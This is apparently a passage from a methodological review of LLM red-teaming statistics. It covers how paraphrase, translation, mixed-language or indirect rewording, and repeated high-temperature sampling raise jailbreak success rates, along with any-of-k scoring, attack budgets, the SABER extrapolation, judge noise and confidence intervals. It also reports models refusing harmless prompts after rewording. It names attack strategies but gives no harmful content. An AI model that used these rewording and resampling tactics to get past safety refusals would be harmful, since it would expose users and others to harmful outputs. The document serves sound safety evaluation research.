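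Some of this sensitivity came from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 wordings per benchmark. On one science test, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across wordings was 28 points when scored by the probabilities it gave to the answer options, but half a point when a language model scored its written answers. The same change in scoring raised the average correlation between different wordings' rankings of the four open-weight models from 0.30 to 0.92.

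A search for stock refusal phrases has a similar weakness, since a model may refuse in different words when the request changes. When Zhou and colleagues tried such a search on replies to their harmful requests, it labelled fewer than 1% as unsafe and missed most of the unsafe replies that their main judge found.

The average score can stay steady across wordings even when the answers to individual questions change. Hua and colleagues also had people grade the answers to a sample of questions in all 12 wordings, using one model for each benchmark. The grade was the same in every wording for 73% of the questions. For the other 27%, the answer was right in some wordings and wrong in others, but these differences largely cancelled out in the average.

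### 370 harmful requests in five forms

Refusals follow the same pattern. Zhou and colleagues took their 370 requests from HarmBench and AdvBench, the collections that Larsen used, and covered physical harm, cyber abuse, fraud and violence. They wrote each request in five forms:

- the original English;
- a paraphrase, made by translating it into a distant language such as Japanese or Finnish and back;
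- a Chinese translation;
- English with some of the noun phrases in Chinese;
- an indirect or hypothetical question.

They mostly used translation software for the rewrites, because a safety-trained language model tends to refuse or distort a harmful request when asked to rephrase it. For the indirect questions, they used a language model, DeepSeek-V3. All five models received the same texts at temperature 0. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged whether each reply contained usable harmful content. Its labels agreed closely with a person's on 185 replies, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

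The table gives the percentage of requests that drew an unsafe reply.

| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Chinese | Mixed languages | Indirect question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6 | 7.3 | 13.5 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 13.2 | 15.1 | 15.1 | 10.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.3 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 13.8 | 20.0 | 19.2 | 6.8 |

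Averaged over the five models, the rate ranged only from 7.9% for indirect questions to 12.5% for Chinese. Zhou and colleagues compared each rewritten form with the original on each model, in 20 tests. Six differences remained significant after correction for the number of tests, and in five of them the rewritten form was safer. The exception was GPT-4o mini in Chinese, where 24 requests became unsafe and 2 became safe. The tests could easily have missed moderate effects, because only 26 requests changed label in a typical comparison.

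Some of the shifts towards safety may not reflect better refusals. The check on the rewrites showed that indirect questions sometimes lost the harmful intent. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, at least a third of replies to Chinese requests neither refused nor gave usable harmful content, compared with about 14% of replies to the originals. Zhou and colleagues also capped replies at 256 tokens, which they acknowledge may have cut off some answers before the harmful part.

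### Requests that fail in at least one form

The rates in the table don't show whether the same requests fail each time, so Zhou and colleagues calculated the union, which is the share of requests that drew an unsafe reply in at least one of the five forms.

| Model | Original | Worst single form | Union | Safe in original, unsafe in another form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6% | 13.5% | 16.8% | 9.2% |
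| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 12.4% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.9% | 27.8% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% | 6.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe replies to about 55 of the 370 original requests. Another 48 requests got unsafe replies only when reworded, for a total of 103. Each reworded form still had a lower rate of unsafe replies than the original, because many of the first 55 requests got safe replies when reworded. Across the five models, the share of requests that got an unsafe reply in at least one form was 3.3 to 12.9 percentage points higher than the rate for the worst single form.

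The union can only grow or stay the same as a tester adds forms. If every request had an independent 5% chance of drawing an unsafe reply in each form, the union would be 5% for one form, 23% for five and 40% for ten, though the model would be no less safe. The gap between the union and the worst form can't be negative either, and a few requests that fail only outside the worst form are enough to make it positive. All five 95% confidence intervals for this gap exclude zero, but that is weak evidence, and the size of the gap is more informative.

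This can bias tests of emotional framing. If a tester tries one neutral wording and ten emotional ones, and counts the emotional version as successful if any of the ten works, the rates in the example above would give 5% for neutral framing and 40% for emotional framing on a model that emotion doesn't affect. Trying ten neutral wordings and scoring them the same way would remove this bias.

Zhou and colleagues also calculated how much of the union a smaller set of forms would cover. On average, one randomly chosen form covered 53%, two covered 73%, three 85% and four 93%. These figures apply only to this set of five, and a sixth form that exposed new failures would lower them all. So they don't show that three wordings are enough for another test, especially one with emotional appeals, which can differ from one another more than a sentence differs from its translation.

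Rewrites that lost the original intent explain little of the result. When Zhou and colleagues left out the rewrites that failed the intent check, the union for Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 27.8% to 25.9%, and the unions for GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 didn't change. The shared translation software wasn't the only cause either, since the indirect questions exposed new failures on their own, in 1.1% to 4.6% of requests on those three models.

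Rewording also made models refuse harmless prompts that they had answered before. Zhou and colleagues rewrote 250 safe prompts from XSTest, a collection of harmless questions that look risky. Depending on the model, 6% to 18% of these prompts got an answer in their original wording and a refusal in another. This is similar to the 5% to 13% of harmful requests for which rewording turned a safe response into an unsafe one. The comparison is rough because the two sets cover different topics, but it suggests that rewording makes models' decisions less predictable in general, rather than only weakening safety.

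The average effect of an emotional appeal can hide changes that cancel out. If an appeal turned 10% of requests from refusal to compliance and another 10% from compliance to refusal, the average effect would be zero. Reporting both counts would show that the appeal had changed 20% of the decisions.

### Why one study found no noise and another found plenty

Some of these changes might have occurred without any rewording. To check, Zhou and colleagues sent the original requests five times at temperature 0 to GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3. None of the 370 requests went from safe to unsafe on either model (95% confidence interval 0% to 1.0%). But Larsen, also using five repeats at temperature 0, found that labels changed for 4.9% to 12.0% of requests.

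Part of the explanation is that the two studies counted different things. Larsen counted any change between refusal, partial compliance and compliance as a flip, including a change from a flat refusal to a vague answer with warnings. Zhou and colleagues counted only new unsafe replies in their noise floor, so the vague answer would have counted only if it contained usable harmful detail.

Zhou and colleagues also ran their judge at temperature 0, while Larsen ran his main judge at 1.0. Across all the temperatures he tested, Larsen's judge labeled two identical replies differently 3.61% of the time for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.44% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B. The judge could therefore add a noticeable number of flips for Qwen and very few for Llama.

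The two sets of requests also differed, though they came from the same collections. Larsen's least stable requests were about copyright, which isn't among Zhou and colleagues' four categories. His models were also small, which may have made them less consistent.

Differences in how the models were served probably explain less. Larsen ran the models himself in batches of 32 requests, while Zhou and colleagues used commercial batch services, which might have been more repeatable. But the text varied more in Zhou's study, which found no new unsafe replies. There, 98% of the repeats from DeepSeek-V3 differed in wording, whereas Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical replies to 73% of Larsen's requests. The labels, the requests and the judge are more likely explanations, though nobody has changed them one at a time to measure how much each contributes.

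A noise floor of zero also doesn't prove that rewording caused every new failure. Zhou and colleagues measured it on only two of the five models, and not on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest gap. They also repeated only the original wording. Replies to a rewrite may be less stable, so a single unsafe reply could be due to chance.

The repeated runs are much better evidence against chance than their second argument, which compares the actual unions with those expected if the five forms were independent measurements at the observed rates. The expected unions are 26% to 58%, well above the actual 12% to 28%. But repeating each request five times in the same form would also produce a smaller union than this calculation predicts, because repeats aren't independent in this sense either: some requests fail almost every time and others almost never.

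### Ambiguous and harmless requests

Wording seems to matter more when the right response is unclear. Uppaal and colleagues tested 115 requests that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, such as diagnosing a security weakness. They sent each request in five wordings to 20 models and checked whether all five of a model's replies were safe.

| Result across the five wordings | Average share of requests |
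|---|---|
| All safe | 53.24% |
| All unsafe | 21.39% |
| Some safe, some unsafe | 25.37% |

The flip rate over wordings in the last row includes an unknown amount of sampling noise. Uppaal and colleagues sent each wording once, and used the default temperature for models they accessed through commercial services. If every reply had slightly less than a 6% chance of getting the less common label, about a quarter of the requests would have mixed results even if all five wordings were identical. Real requests vary in how close they are to the limit, so noise probably explains only part of the 25%, but the study has no noise floor from which to estimate how much.

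The automatic grader probably also missed some unsafe replies. On ambiguous requests, four human annotators rated the harm an average of 0.71 points higher than the grader did, on a scale from 0 to 3. All of those replies came from one model, Llama 3.3 70B, so the gap might differ for other models.

Uppaal and colleagues also scored how helpful each safe reply was, from 0 to 1, and gave unsafe replies a 0. For GPT-5.4, the gap between the highest and lowest of the five scores averaged 0.27, but only 0.08 among safe replies, so most of the variation came from unsafe replies. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was 0.32 overall and 0.23 among safe replies, so the wording also affected how helpful its safe replies were.

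Anonto and colleagues studied the opposite error, refusing harmless requests. They took 2,000 harmless prompts that resemble risky ones, generated five variants of each, and tested nine models at temperature 0 on the roughly 10,000 prompts that remained after filtering. Some variants deliberately softened or hardened a keyword, so not all are strict paraphrases.

Their main measure, the confusion rate, is the share of refused prompts that the model processes very differently from similar prompts it accepted. They compare each refused prompt with the five most similar accepted prompts and calculate the difference from the model's internal representation of the words and the probabilities it gives them. The confusion rate is easy to mistake for a flip rate.

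The five accepted prompts can come from anywhere in the collection, so they may not be versions of the refused one. A large difference might also mean that the prompts aren't equivalent, in which case treating them differently could be reasonable. Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B each refused about 4.7% of the prompts, but their confusion rates were 40.9% and 0.4%. We can't tell from these rates which model changed its decision more often when someone reworded a request.

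The refusal rates also don't show how much the result changes with wording. Mistral 7B refused 499 prompts, and the share of the 2,000 groups of variants containing both a refusal and an acceptance could be anywhere from zero, if the refusals filled whole groups, to about 25%, if each fell in a different group. Anonto and colleagues also counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, a method that found far more refusals from GPT-5 mini than Jordan's judges did.

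### Are newer models less sensitive?

On ordinary tasks, the accuracy of the strongest recent models does seem to vary less with wording. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), frontier models answered 97% to 99% of law-school admission questions correctly whether they received no added instructions, an expert persona or a restricted answer format. The paper showed that every difference was smaller than 2 points for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, but could not show this for the small models. But a model that gets nearly everything right has little room to vary, so an easy test can make it look less sensitive than it is.

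Other comparisons broadly favour larger or more heavily trained models:

- *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports several times more variation between prompts in its two small models than in its larger ones.
- *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) finds that models trained to follow instructions are less sensitive than the base models they came from.
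- *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) changed the format of software specifications. The gap between the best and worst format was 0.17 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.67 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but 0.92 for GPT-5 and 0.83 for GPT-5 mini. With only 90 trials over six models, these gaps are very uncertain.

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested ten models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and found no significant link between size and prompt sensitivity. When the models judged whether film reviews were positive, the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model varied by less than 3 percentage points between prompts, while that of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model varied by 92 points.

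It's less clear that refusals have become steadier. A newer model may interpret every wording of a request equally well and still refuse some but not others. *Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) found that grammatical form strongly affected attack success in all 16 open-weight models tested, and that the larger model was more sensitive in three of eight families.

Larger models weren't consistently less sensitive to rewording in Zhou and colleagues' results either. Gemini 2.5 Pro had more than twice as many new failures under rewording as the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, while GPT-4o had somewhat fewer than GPT-4o mini. All five of their models are older than GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which sometimes reversed a refusal when Jordan sent the same borderline prompt again. For current models, a tester would have to measure sensitivity to wording directly, by sending several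 neutral and several emotional wordings of each request and collecting more than one reply to each.

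## What counts as success when a request is tried many times?

When a tester tries the same request several times, the results can be scored in more than one way. Suppose a model fulfils a request in 3 of 10 attempts. The tester can score the request as 30%, as a full success because at least one attempt worked, or as a failure because some attempts didn't. Averaging each score over all requests gives the single-try rate, the any-of-k rate and the all-of-k rate, respectively, where k is the number of attempts per request.

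The single-try rate describes what someone who sends the request once can expect. The any-of-k rate measures exposure to a user who keeps trying and needs only one compliant reply. The all-of-k rate measures how reliable a success is. Subtracting the any-of-k rate from 100% gives how often a model refuses every time.

The studies in this section tested plain harmful requests or versions altered by automated attacks, and none used emotional framing. The formulas also apply to emotionally framed requests, but the measured rates may not.

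### Two models that swap places

Let p be the chance that one attempt at a particular request succeeds, and suppose the attempts are independent. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k,

and the chance that all k succeed is

p^k.

The table applies both formulas to ten attempts at each of ten invented requests. The last two columns show how many of the ten requests have each value of p for two hypothetical models.

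| p | Any of 10 | All of 10 | Requests, model A | Requests, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100% | 59.9% | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 1 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 99.4% | 0.01% | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 89.3% | under 0.01% | 0 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 40.1% | under 0.01% | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 7 | 0 |

Averaging over the ten requests gives:

| Rate | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Single try | 24% | 16% |
| Any of 10 | 30% | 71% |
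| All of 10 | 12% | 0.001% |

Model B looks safer than model A when each request is tried once, but much less safe when each is tried ten times. Model A never fulfils seven of the requests, so extra attempts gain almost nothing, while model B has at least a small chance of fulfilling each one. Model B's any-of-k rate catches up after only two attempts, at 28% against 27%.

The any-of-k rate has to be calculated for each request before averaging. Putting model A's average of 24% into the first formula gives an any-of-10 rate of 94%, when the correct figure is 30%. A published single-try rate therefore can't be converted into an any-of-k rate without knowing how the chance of success varies between requests.

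The success rule can also change the size of an emotion effect. Suppose an appeal raises the chance of compliance from 0.1% to 2% on every request. The single-try effect is 1.9 percentage points, which a small study would probably miss. If one success in 50 attempts counts, the neutral rate is 5% and the emotional rate is 64%, a difference of 59 points. If an appeal instead raises the chance from 90% to 99%, the any-of-10 rate barely changes, but the all-of-10 rate rises from 35% to 90%.

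The formulas assume that attempts are independent, which is a strong assumption. At temperature 0, repeats of the same text usually get the same label, so ten attempts may achieve little more than one. A distressed user is also likely to plead again in the same conversation, where the model's earlier refusals are still in context. The formulas don't cover that case, so a tester would have to run those conversations to measure the success rate.

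With n logged replies to a request, of which c succeeded, a tester can estimate the any-of-k rate without knowing p. The estimate is the share of all possible groups of k replies that contain at least one success:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies from n. With 3 successes in 10 replies and k = 5, this gives 92%. Putting the observed 30% into the earlier formula would give 83%, because that method underestimates the rate on average. The group method only works if n is at least k.

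### One reply against the best of 392

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that mixed these rates. Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 89% for their own attack and 31% for an older one on Llama 2 13B Chat, a 2023 model. For the older attack, they sampled one reply per request. For their own, they sampled 8 replies under each of 49 decoding settings (temperature and related limits on which tokens the model may draw), and a scoring model picked the most promising of the 392 replies. They were therefore comparing something close to an any-of-392 rate, the 89%, with a single-try rate of 31%.

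A request that succeeds only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the two attacks' success rates can't show which attack is more effective. The older attack generates 500 successive versions of its text for each request. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest trying 392 of those versions and counting a success if any works.

They then tested whether the decoding settings themselves had made the models less safe. For the Llama 2 experiment mentioned earlier, they drew 49 replies to each request under each of the 49 settings. The average single-try rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the any-of-49 rate rose with temperature because the chances for individual requests spread out. Huang and colleagues had concluded that some settings make models more vulnerable, but this was mostly untrue for a single attempt.

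The any-of-k rate can rise sharply while the single-try rate stays the same. Suppose a model always fulfils 20 of 100 requests and never fulfils the rest, so that its single-try rate and its any-of-49 rate are both 20%. If a higher temperature lowers the chance of fulfilment to 80% for each of those 20 requests and raises it to 5% for each of the other 80, the single-try rate is still 20%, but the any-of-49 rate is 94%. Llama 2 is an old model, and the chances could be spread very differently across requests in a current one, so a tester would need to collect repeated replies from the current model to find out.

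Resending the original request can also work about as well as an elaborate attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests 50 times each to Llama 2 7B Chat at temperature 2.0, and 83% succeeded at least once. In a study by Chu and colleagues, which allowed about 50 attempts, the best of 17 attacks reached 88% on that model, and many of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the 5-point gap means little. For a fair comparison, the neutral request needs as many attempts as the emotional one, just as it needs as many wordings.

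Judge errors may account for part of the 83%. If a judge wrongly labels 2% of refusals as successes, and its errors are independent, a request that the model refuses all 50 times still has a 64% chance of being counted as a success. At temperature 2.0, replies are often incoherent, which may make such errors more common. Some of the 160 requests also weren't clearly harmful. Before reporting an any-of-k rate, a tester should have a person check the replies scored as successes, especially when a request has only one.

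Papers sometimes use the same name for different success rates. Some use "Top-1" for the share of requests that succeed with at least one of several attack texts, as in the union over wordings described earlier. *GPTFuzzer*, a paper on automated attacks, uses it for the success rate of the single best text across all requests. With ten emotional templates, the first definition could give 60% and the second 15% on the same replies.

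Picking the template with the highest score also tends to overstate its success rate. Suppose 20 templates all have a true success rate of 10%, and a tester tries each on the same 100 requests. If the results are independent, the best one will score around 16% by luck. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish this in-sample rate from the rate on new requests, where the same template would score about 10%.

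### Giving every attack the same number of attempts

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 automated and hand-written attacks, allowing each the same number of replies, B, from the tested model. It reports the share of requests that succeed within B replies, an any-of-k rate with k = B. Refusals and blocked replies count towards B, as do any replies an attack uses to prepare. If a service returns several samples at once, each one counts.

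Two attacks were compared on 200 harmful requests against Llama 3.1 8B: TAP, which uses a second language model to revise its prompt, and Best-of-N sampling, which changes the prompt randomly on each attempt. Their ranking depended on B.

| Attempts allowed | TAP | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60.5% | 43.5% |
| 100 | 91.5% | 96.0% |

TAP leads by 34 requests early on, while Best-of-N later leads by only 9. The evidence that the gap closes is therefore stronger than the evidence that the order reverses. A table with only the 100-attempt results would hide a large difference between the methods for anyone who stops after five attempts.

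The tested models ran at temperature 0, so nearly all the variety came from changes in the text. Resending a template would mostly return the same reply, so He and colleagues report the score of an attack with eight templates after eight attempts, even when other attacks get 100. A tester with eight emotional templates would face the same limit, and could get more varied attempts by raising the temperature or writing more templates.

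He and colleagues stop testing a request at its first success. This saves money and doesn't affect the any-of-k rate, but it makes the single-try and all-of-k rates harder to recover. Suppose one request always succeeds, another never does, and the limit is 100 attempts per request. The log will contain one success in 101 attempts, though the single-try rate is 50%. Using only the first attempt at each request avoids this error. An all-of-k rate for k above 1 can't be calculated from such a log without further assumptions.

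The same number of attempts can take different amounts of effort, because the count leaves out the length of the texts, the price of the service and the time people spend writing templates, which could be considerable for convincing emotional appeals. He and colleagues also didn't test conversations with several turns. They point out that commercial services limit usage and may suspend accounts that keep sending harmful requests, which matters when choosing B. A rate that counts any success in 1,000 attempts is relevant to someone with many accounts or their own copy of the model, but probably not to one upset user.

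### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Sending each request 1,000 times is expensive, so it would help to predict the result from fewer attempts. The obvious method, estimating each request's chance of success p from 100 attempts and computing 1 − (1 − p)^1000, can fail when p is small. A request with a true 1% chance of success has a 37% probability of producing no successes in 100 attempts. The estimate of p is then zero, and so is the predicted chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts, even though the request would almost certainly succeed at least once.

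Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, avoid this by estimating the spread of chances across all the requests together. Their method, SABER, assumes that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. When α is below 1, many requests have chances close to zero. The method has three steps:

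1. Send each request n times and count its successes.
2. Find the α and β that make those counts most likely, allowing for chance in each count.
3. Use the fitted curve to predict the share of requests that would still have failed after N attempts.

For a Beta distribution, the average of (1 − p)^N has an exact formula, and for large N it is roughly proportional to N^(−α). Feng and colleagues got their best results in most cases by starting from the share that had failed after n attempts and shrinking it:

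share failed after N = (share failed after n) × (n/N)^α.

Say 20% of requests have resisted 100 attempts. With α = 0.4, the predicted share that resists 1,000 is 0.2 × 0.1^0.4, or 8%. With α = 0.15, it is 14%, because more of the remaining requests have tiny chances. (One passage in the paper associates a small α with faster growth in risk, but the formula implies the opposite.)

The fitted curves also explain why two attacks that Feng and colleagues tested on GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller OpenAI model from 2025, switched rank as attempts increased. One attack used a model trained to write adversarial endings, and the other made random changes to the text. The curves imply single-try success rates of about 27% for the trained attack and 15% for the random changes. But the random changes had a larger α (0.37 against 0.16), so they overtook the trained attack by 15 attempts and reached 93% after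 1,000 attempts, compared with 75% for the trained attack.

To test the predictions, Feng and colleagues ran 10,000 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests for every combination of three attacks, two models and two judges. Using only 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted the any-of-1,000 rate with an average error of 1.66 percentage points over the 12 combinations, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. The paper's introduction gives 1.25 for what appears to be the same test, but the 12 errors in the results average 1.66.

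SABER could also predict from much less data. With 10 attempts per request, it predicted an any-of-50 rate of 93.05% for one combination, where the true rate was 93.3%. The obvious method predicted 70.57%. SABER can also estimate how many attempts an attack would need to succeed on 95% of requests. In three such tests, it predicted 466 attempts when the true number was 484, 382 when it was 320, and 197 when it was 223.

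SABER can overestimate the success rate if the model never fulfils some of the requests. Under a Beta distribution with α above zero, every request has some chance of success, so the predicted rate always approaches 100% as attempts increase. If a filter blocks a fifth of the requests every time, the true rate can't exceed 80%. Feng and colleagues describe a version with a separate share of impossible requests, but that share is hard to estimate from 100 attempts. A request with a 0.1% chance of success looks impossible about 90% of the time because it produces no success in 100 attempts, but it has a 63% chance of succeeding within 1,000.

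The Beta distribution also failed the paper's statistical checks for three of the 12 combinations, apparently because too many requests had chances near 0 or 1. The predictions for those three were still fairly good, with errors of 0.5, 2.3 and 6.1 points. The 6.1-point error was the largest of all 12, on a true rate of 88.6%. SABER predicted too low a rate in nine of the 12 combinations and too high a rate in two, so a developer who relies on it will usually underestimate the risk slightly.

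The values of α and β apply only to the set of requests, attack, model and judge used to estimate them. An emotional appeal may change how the chance of success varies across requests, so testers can't rely on a curve fitted to neutral requests to predict results for emotional ones. They need to make repeated attempts in both conditions and fit a separate curve to each.

### When every judgement must agree

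Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) argue that a single success is too weak a standard. They count an attack as successful only if the judge labels it harmful k times out of k. They tested four automated attacks on five open-weight models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, using two versions of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, as judges. Raising k from 1 to 10 lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations they tried. One attack's rate fell from 96% to 80%. The abstract, however, mentions drops of up to 30 points.

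When the judge ran at temperature 0, the drop disappeared and the ten-judgement rate equalled the one-judgement rate. This suggests that the judge was scoring the same reply each time, since new replies would probably have changed some labels even with a perfectly consistent judge. The drop therefore measures judge noise on identical replies, which Larsen also found, and is weak evidence of whether the attack would work again.

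Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that a single judgement overstates success by 12 to 24 points. The drop in measured success when repeated judgements must all agree doesn't support this on its own, because requiring agreement can never raise the rate. Suppose every reply is harmful and each judgement has an independent 95% chance of labelling it harmful. One judgement per reply gives a success rate of 95%, close to the true 100%, while requiring ten out of ten gives 60%. Averaging the ten labels would reduce the noise without lowering the rate, and comparing them with a person's labels would show whether the judge is biased.

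The paper also contradicts itself on the effect of judge temperature. In its list of contributions, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 inflates the single-judgement rate by up to 54 points. In the results section, the same change lowers rates by 15 to 54 points, and the largest drop, from 86% to 32%, is for ten judgements. The results section is more plausible. If the judge labelled each reply in that 86% harmful about 91% of the time instead of always, all ten judgements would be harmful for about 39% of those replies (0.91^10), and 0.39 × 86% is about 33%.

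The evidence on random seeds is thin. Monteuuis and colleagues ran each attack with five seeds and found that success rates differed by up to 20 points for most combinations, and by 50 points for Best-of-N with the larger judge. But this test used only ten prompts, so a single changed label moved the rate by 10 points. An appendix instead bases the confidence intervals on 5,000 results, from 1,000 prompts with five seeds each. For a success rate of 80%, the margin would then be about 1 point either way. With ten prompts and five seeds, it would be 11 points even if all 50 results were independent, which they aren't.

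Repeated success is more useful for choosing which attack texts to keep. In a separate test, Monteuuis and colleagues required ten successes in a row, rather than one, before accepting a text. This raised the later ten-judgement success rate by 12 to 30 points. If a tester tries many emotional wordings and keeps those that worked once, some will have worked by luck, and their success rate will fall on the next attempt. The replies used to choose a wording therefore shouldn't count towards its measured success rate.

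## How uncertain is one measured rate?

Suppose a tester sends 100 emotionally framed requests once each, and the judge marks 20 replies as successes. If the 100 results are independent, a 95% confidence interval for the attack success rate runs from about 13% to 29%. If every request used the same emotional template, the rate for emotional appeals in general is more uncertain than this interval suggests, and the tester can't estimate how much more from these 100 results.

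The formulas in this section apply to any success-or-failure label. The published measurements used as examples cover plain harmful requests, reading questions, mathematics, programming and decisions about everyday accidents, and none used emotional framing.

### Intervals for independent results

The simple interval described earlier is the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which is 12.2% to 27.8% for 20 successes in 100. It relies on the normal approximation, which assumes that the measured rates from many repetitions of the study would form a bell curve. The approximation works well for rates near 50% and badly for rates near 0% or 100%. If none of the 100 requests succeeds, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though 100 refusals don't prove that the model never complies. With one, two or three successes, the lower end falls below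 zero.

The Wilson interval works backwards. It contains every true rate p for which the measured rate p̂ lies within z standard errors, with the standard error calculated from p instead of p̂:

|p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n).

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

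With 20 successes in 100, this is (0.2192 ± 0.0807)/1.0384, or 13.3% to 28.9%.

The Clopper–Pearson interval, also called the exact interval, uses the binomial distribution directly. Its lower end is the true rate at which 20 or more successes would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper end is the rate at which 20 or fewer would. For independent results, it contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but it's usually a little too wide.

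| Method | 20 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 12.2% to 27.8% | −0.7% to 4.7% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 13.3% to 28.9% | 0.6% to 7.0% | 0% to 3.7% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 12.7% to 29.2% | 0.2% to 7.0% | 0% to 3.6% |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these methods on 80,000 simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions each. The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the normal approximation for large samples. With 100 questions, 95% intervals based on that approximation contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and coverage was lower with fewer questions. Wilson intervals performed well at every size.

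That 92.5% is an average over true rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, and coverage is lower for a model that rarely complies. If the true rate is 2%, there's a 13% chance of no successes in 100 requests. The normal interval is then 0% to 0%, which misses the true rate, so its coverage can't exceed 87%.

Bowyer and colleagues don't give a sample size above which the normal approximation is safe, because it varies by case. The Wilson interval is just as easy to calculate and works just as well in large samples, so there's little reason to use the normal interval for a single rate. Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian interval that treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely before the test. For 20 successes in 100, it's almost the same as the Wilson interval.

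### When nothing succeeds

If a model refuses all n independent requests, the question is how high its true rate could plausibly be. A model with rate p refuses all of them with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the one-sided 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For 0 successes in 100, the bound is 2.95%. The exact interval in the table ends at 3.6% because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Either is correct, as long as the tester says which.

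Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that current benchmarks are large enough for common kinds of harm and far too small for rare ones. No successes in 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, gives an upper bound of 0.57%. But a model with a true rate of 0.1% would still pass all 520 prompts 59.4% of the time. To reduce that chance to 5%, a tester would need about 3,000 prompts, compared with about 300 for a true rate of 1%. (Showing that one model is safer than another takes far more, as Kaur also calculates.)

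Kaur calculates how much a run with no successful attacks should change someone's mind about a model's attack success rate. If the rate is either 1% or 0.5%, a run of 520 attempts with no successes is about 14 times as likely under the lower rate, since (0.995/0.99)^520 ≈ 14, so it is strong evidence for the lower rate. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, the same result is only 1.3 times as likely under the lower rate, so it is very weak evidence.

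By this measure, a clean run can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure, and Kaur gives a ratio of 1.4 for the 1% case. A model with a 1% rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure also favours the lower rate, but less strongly than a clean run does. A reproducible failure still proves that the model can produce the harmful output, a possibility that no number of refusals can rule out.

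The bound also applies only to requests and wordings like those in the test. A model that refuses 100 guilt-laden requests might comply with one that includes a threat of self-harm, and the 3% bound doesn't cover that case. If the judge recognises only two thirds of real successes, the bound for 0 in 100 rises to about 4.4%.

### What counts as one result?

All of these intervals depend on n, the number of independent results, which is often smaller than the number of replies. Kaur discusses a case from the model card for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts at temperature 1, for a total of 1,640. In four cases, a response was judged more harmful than a fixed refusal.

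If the prompt is the unit, the rate is 4 of 328, or 1.2%, with an exact interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, this is the share of prompts that produced at least one harmful response in five tries. The single-try rate can't be calculated from the published figures, because the four flagged prompts could have produced anywhere from 4 to 20 harmful responses, or a rate between 0.2% and 1.2%. The true count was probably between those extremes, since the model card mentions that in one flagged case the model went wrong in about half of its responses.

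Even the full count wouldn't justify using n = 1,640 in the interval formula. Suppose all five responses to each of the four flagged prompts were harmful. That would be 20 of 1,640, again 1.2%, but the exact formula would give an interval of about 0.7% to 1.9%. This is much narrower than the interval for 328 prompts, even though the other four responses to each prompt only repeated the first one's result.

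When an emotional appeal develops over several turns, the whole conversation counts as one trial. The model's third reply depends on its first two, and a tester who adapts each plea to the last refusal adds to that dependence. Kaur likewise counts an expert's hundred probes as one trial when each is based on the reply to the previous one. A second trial has to start with nothing carried over from the first.

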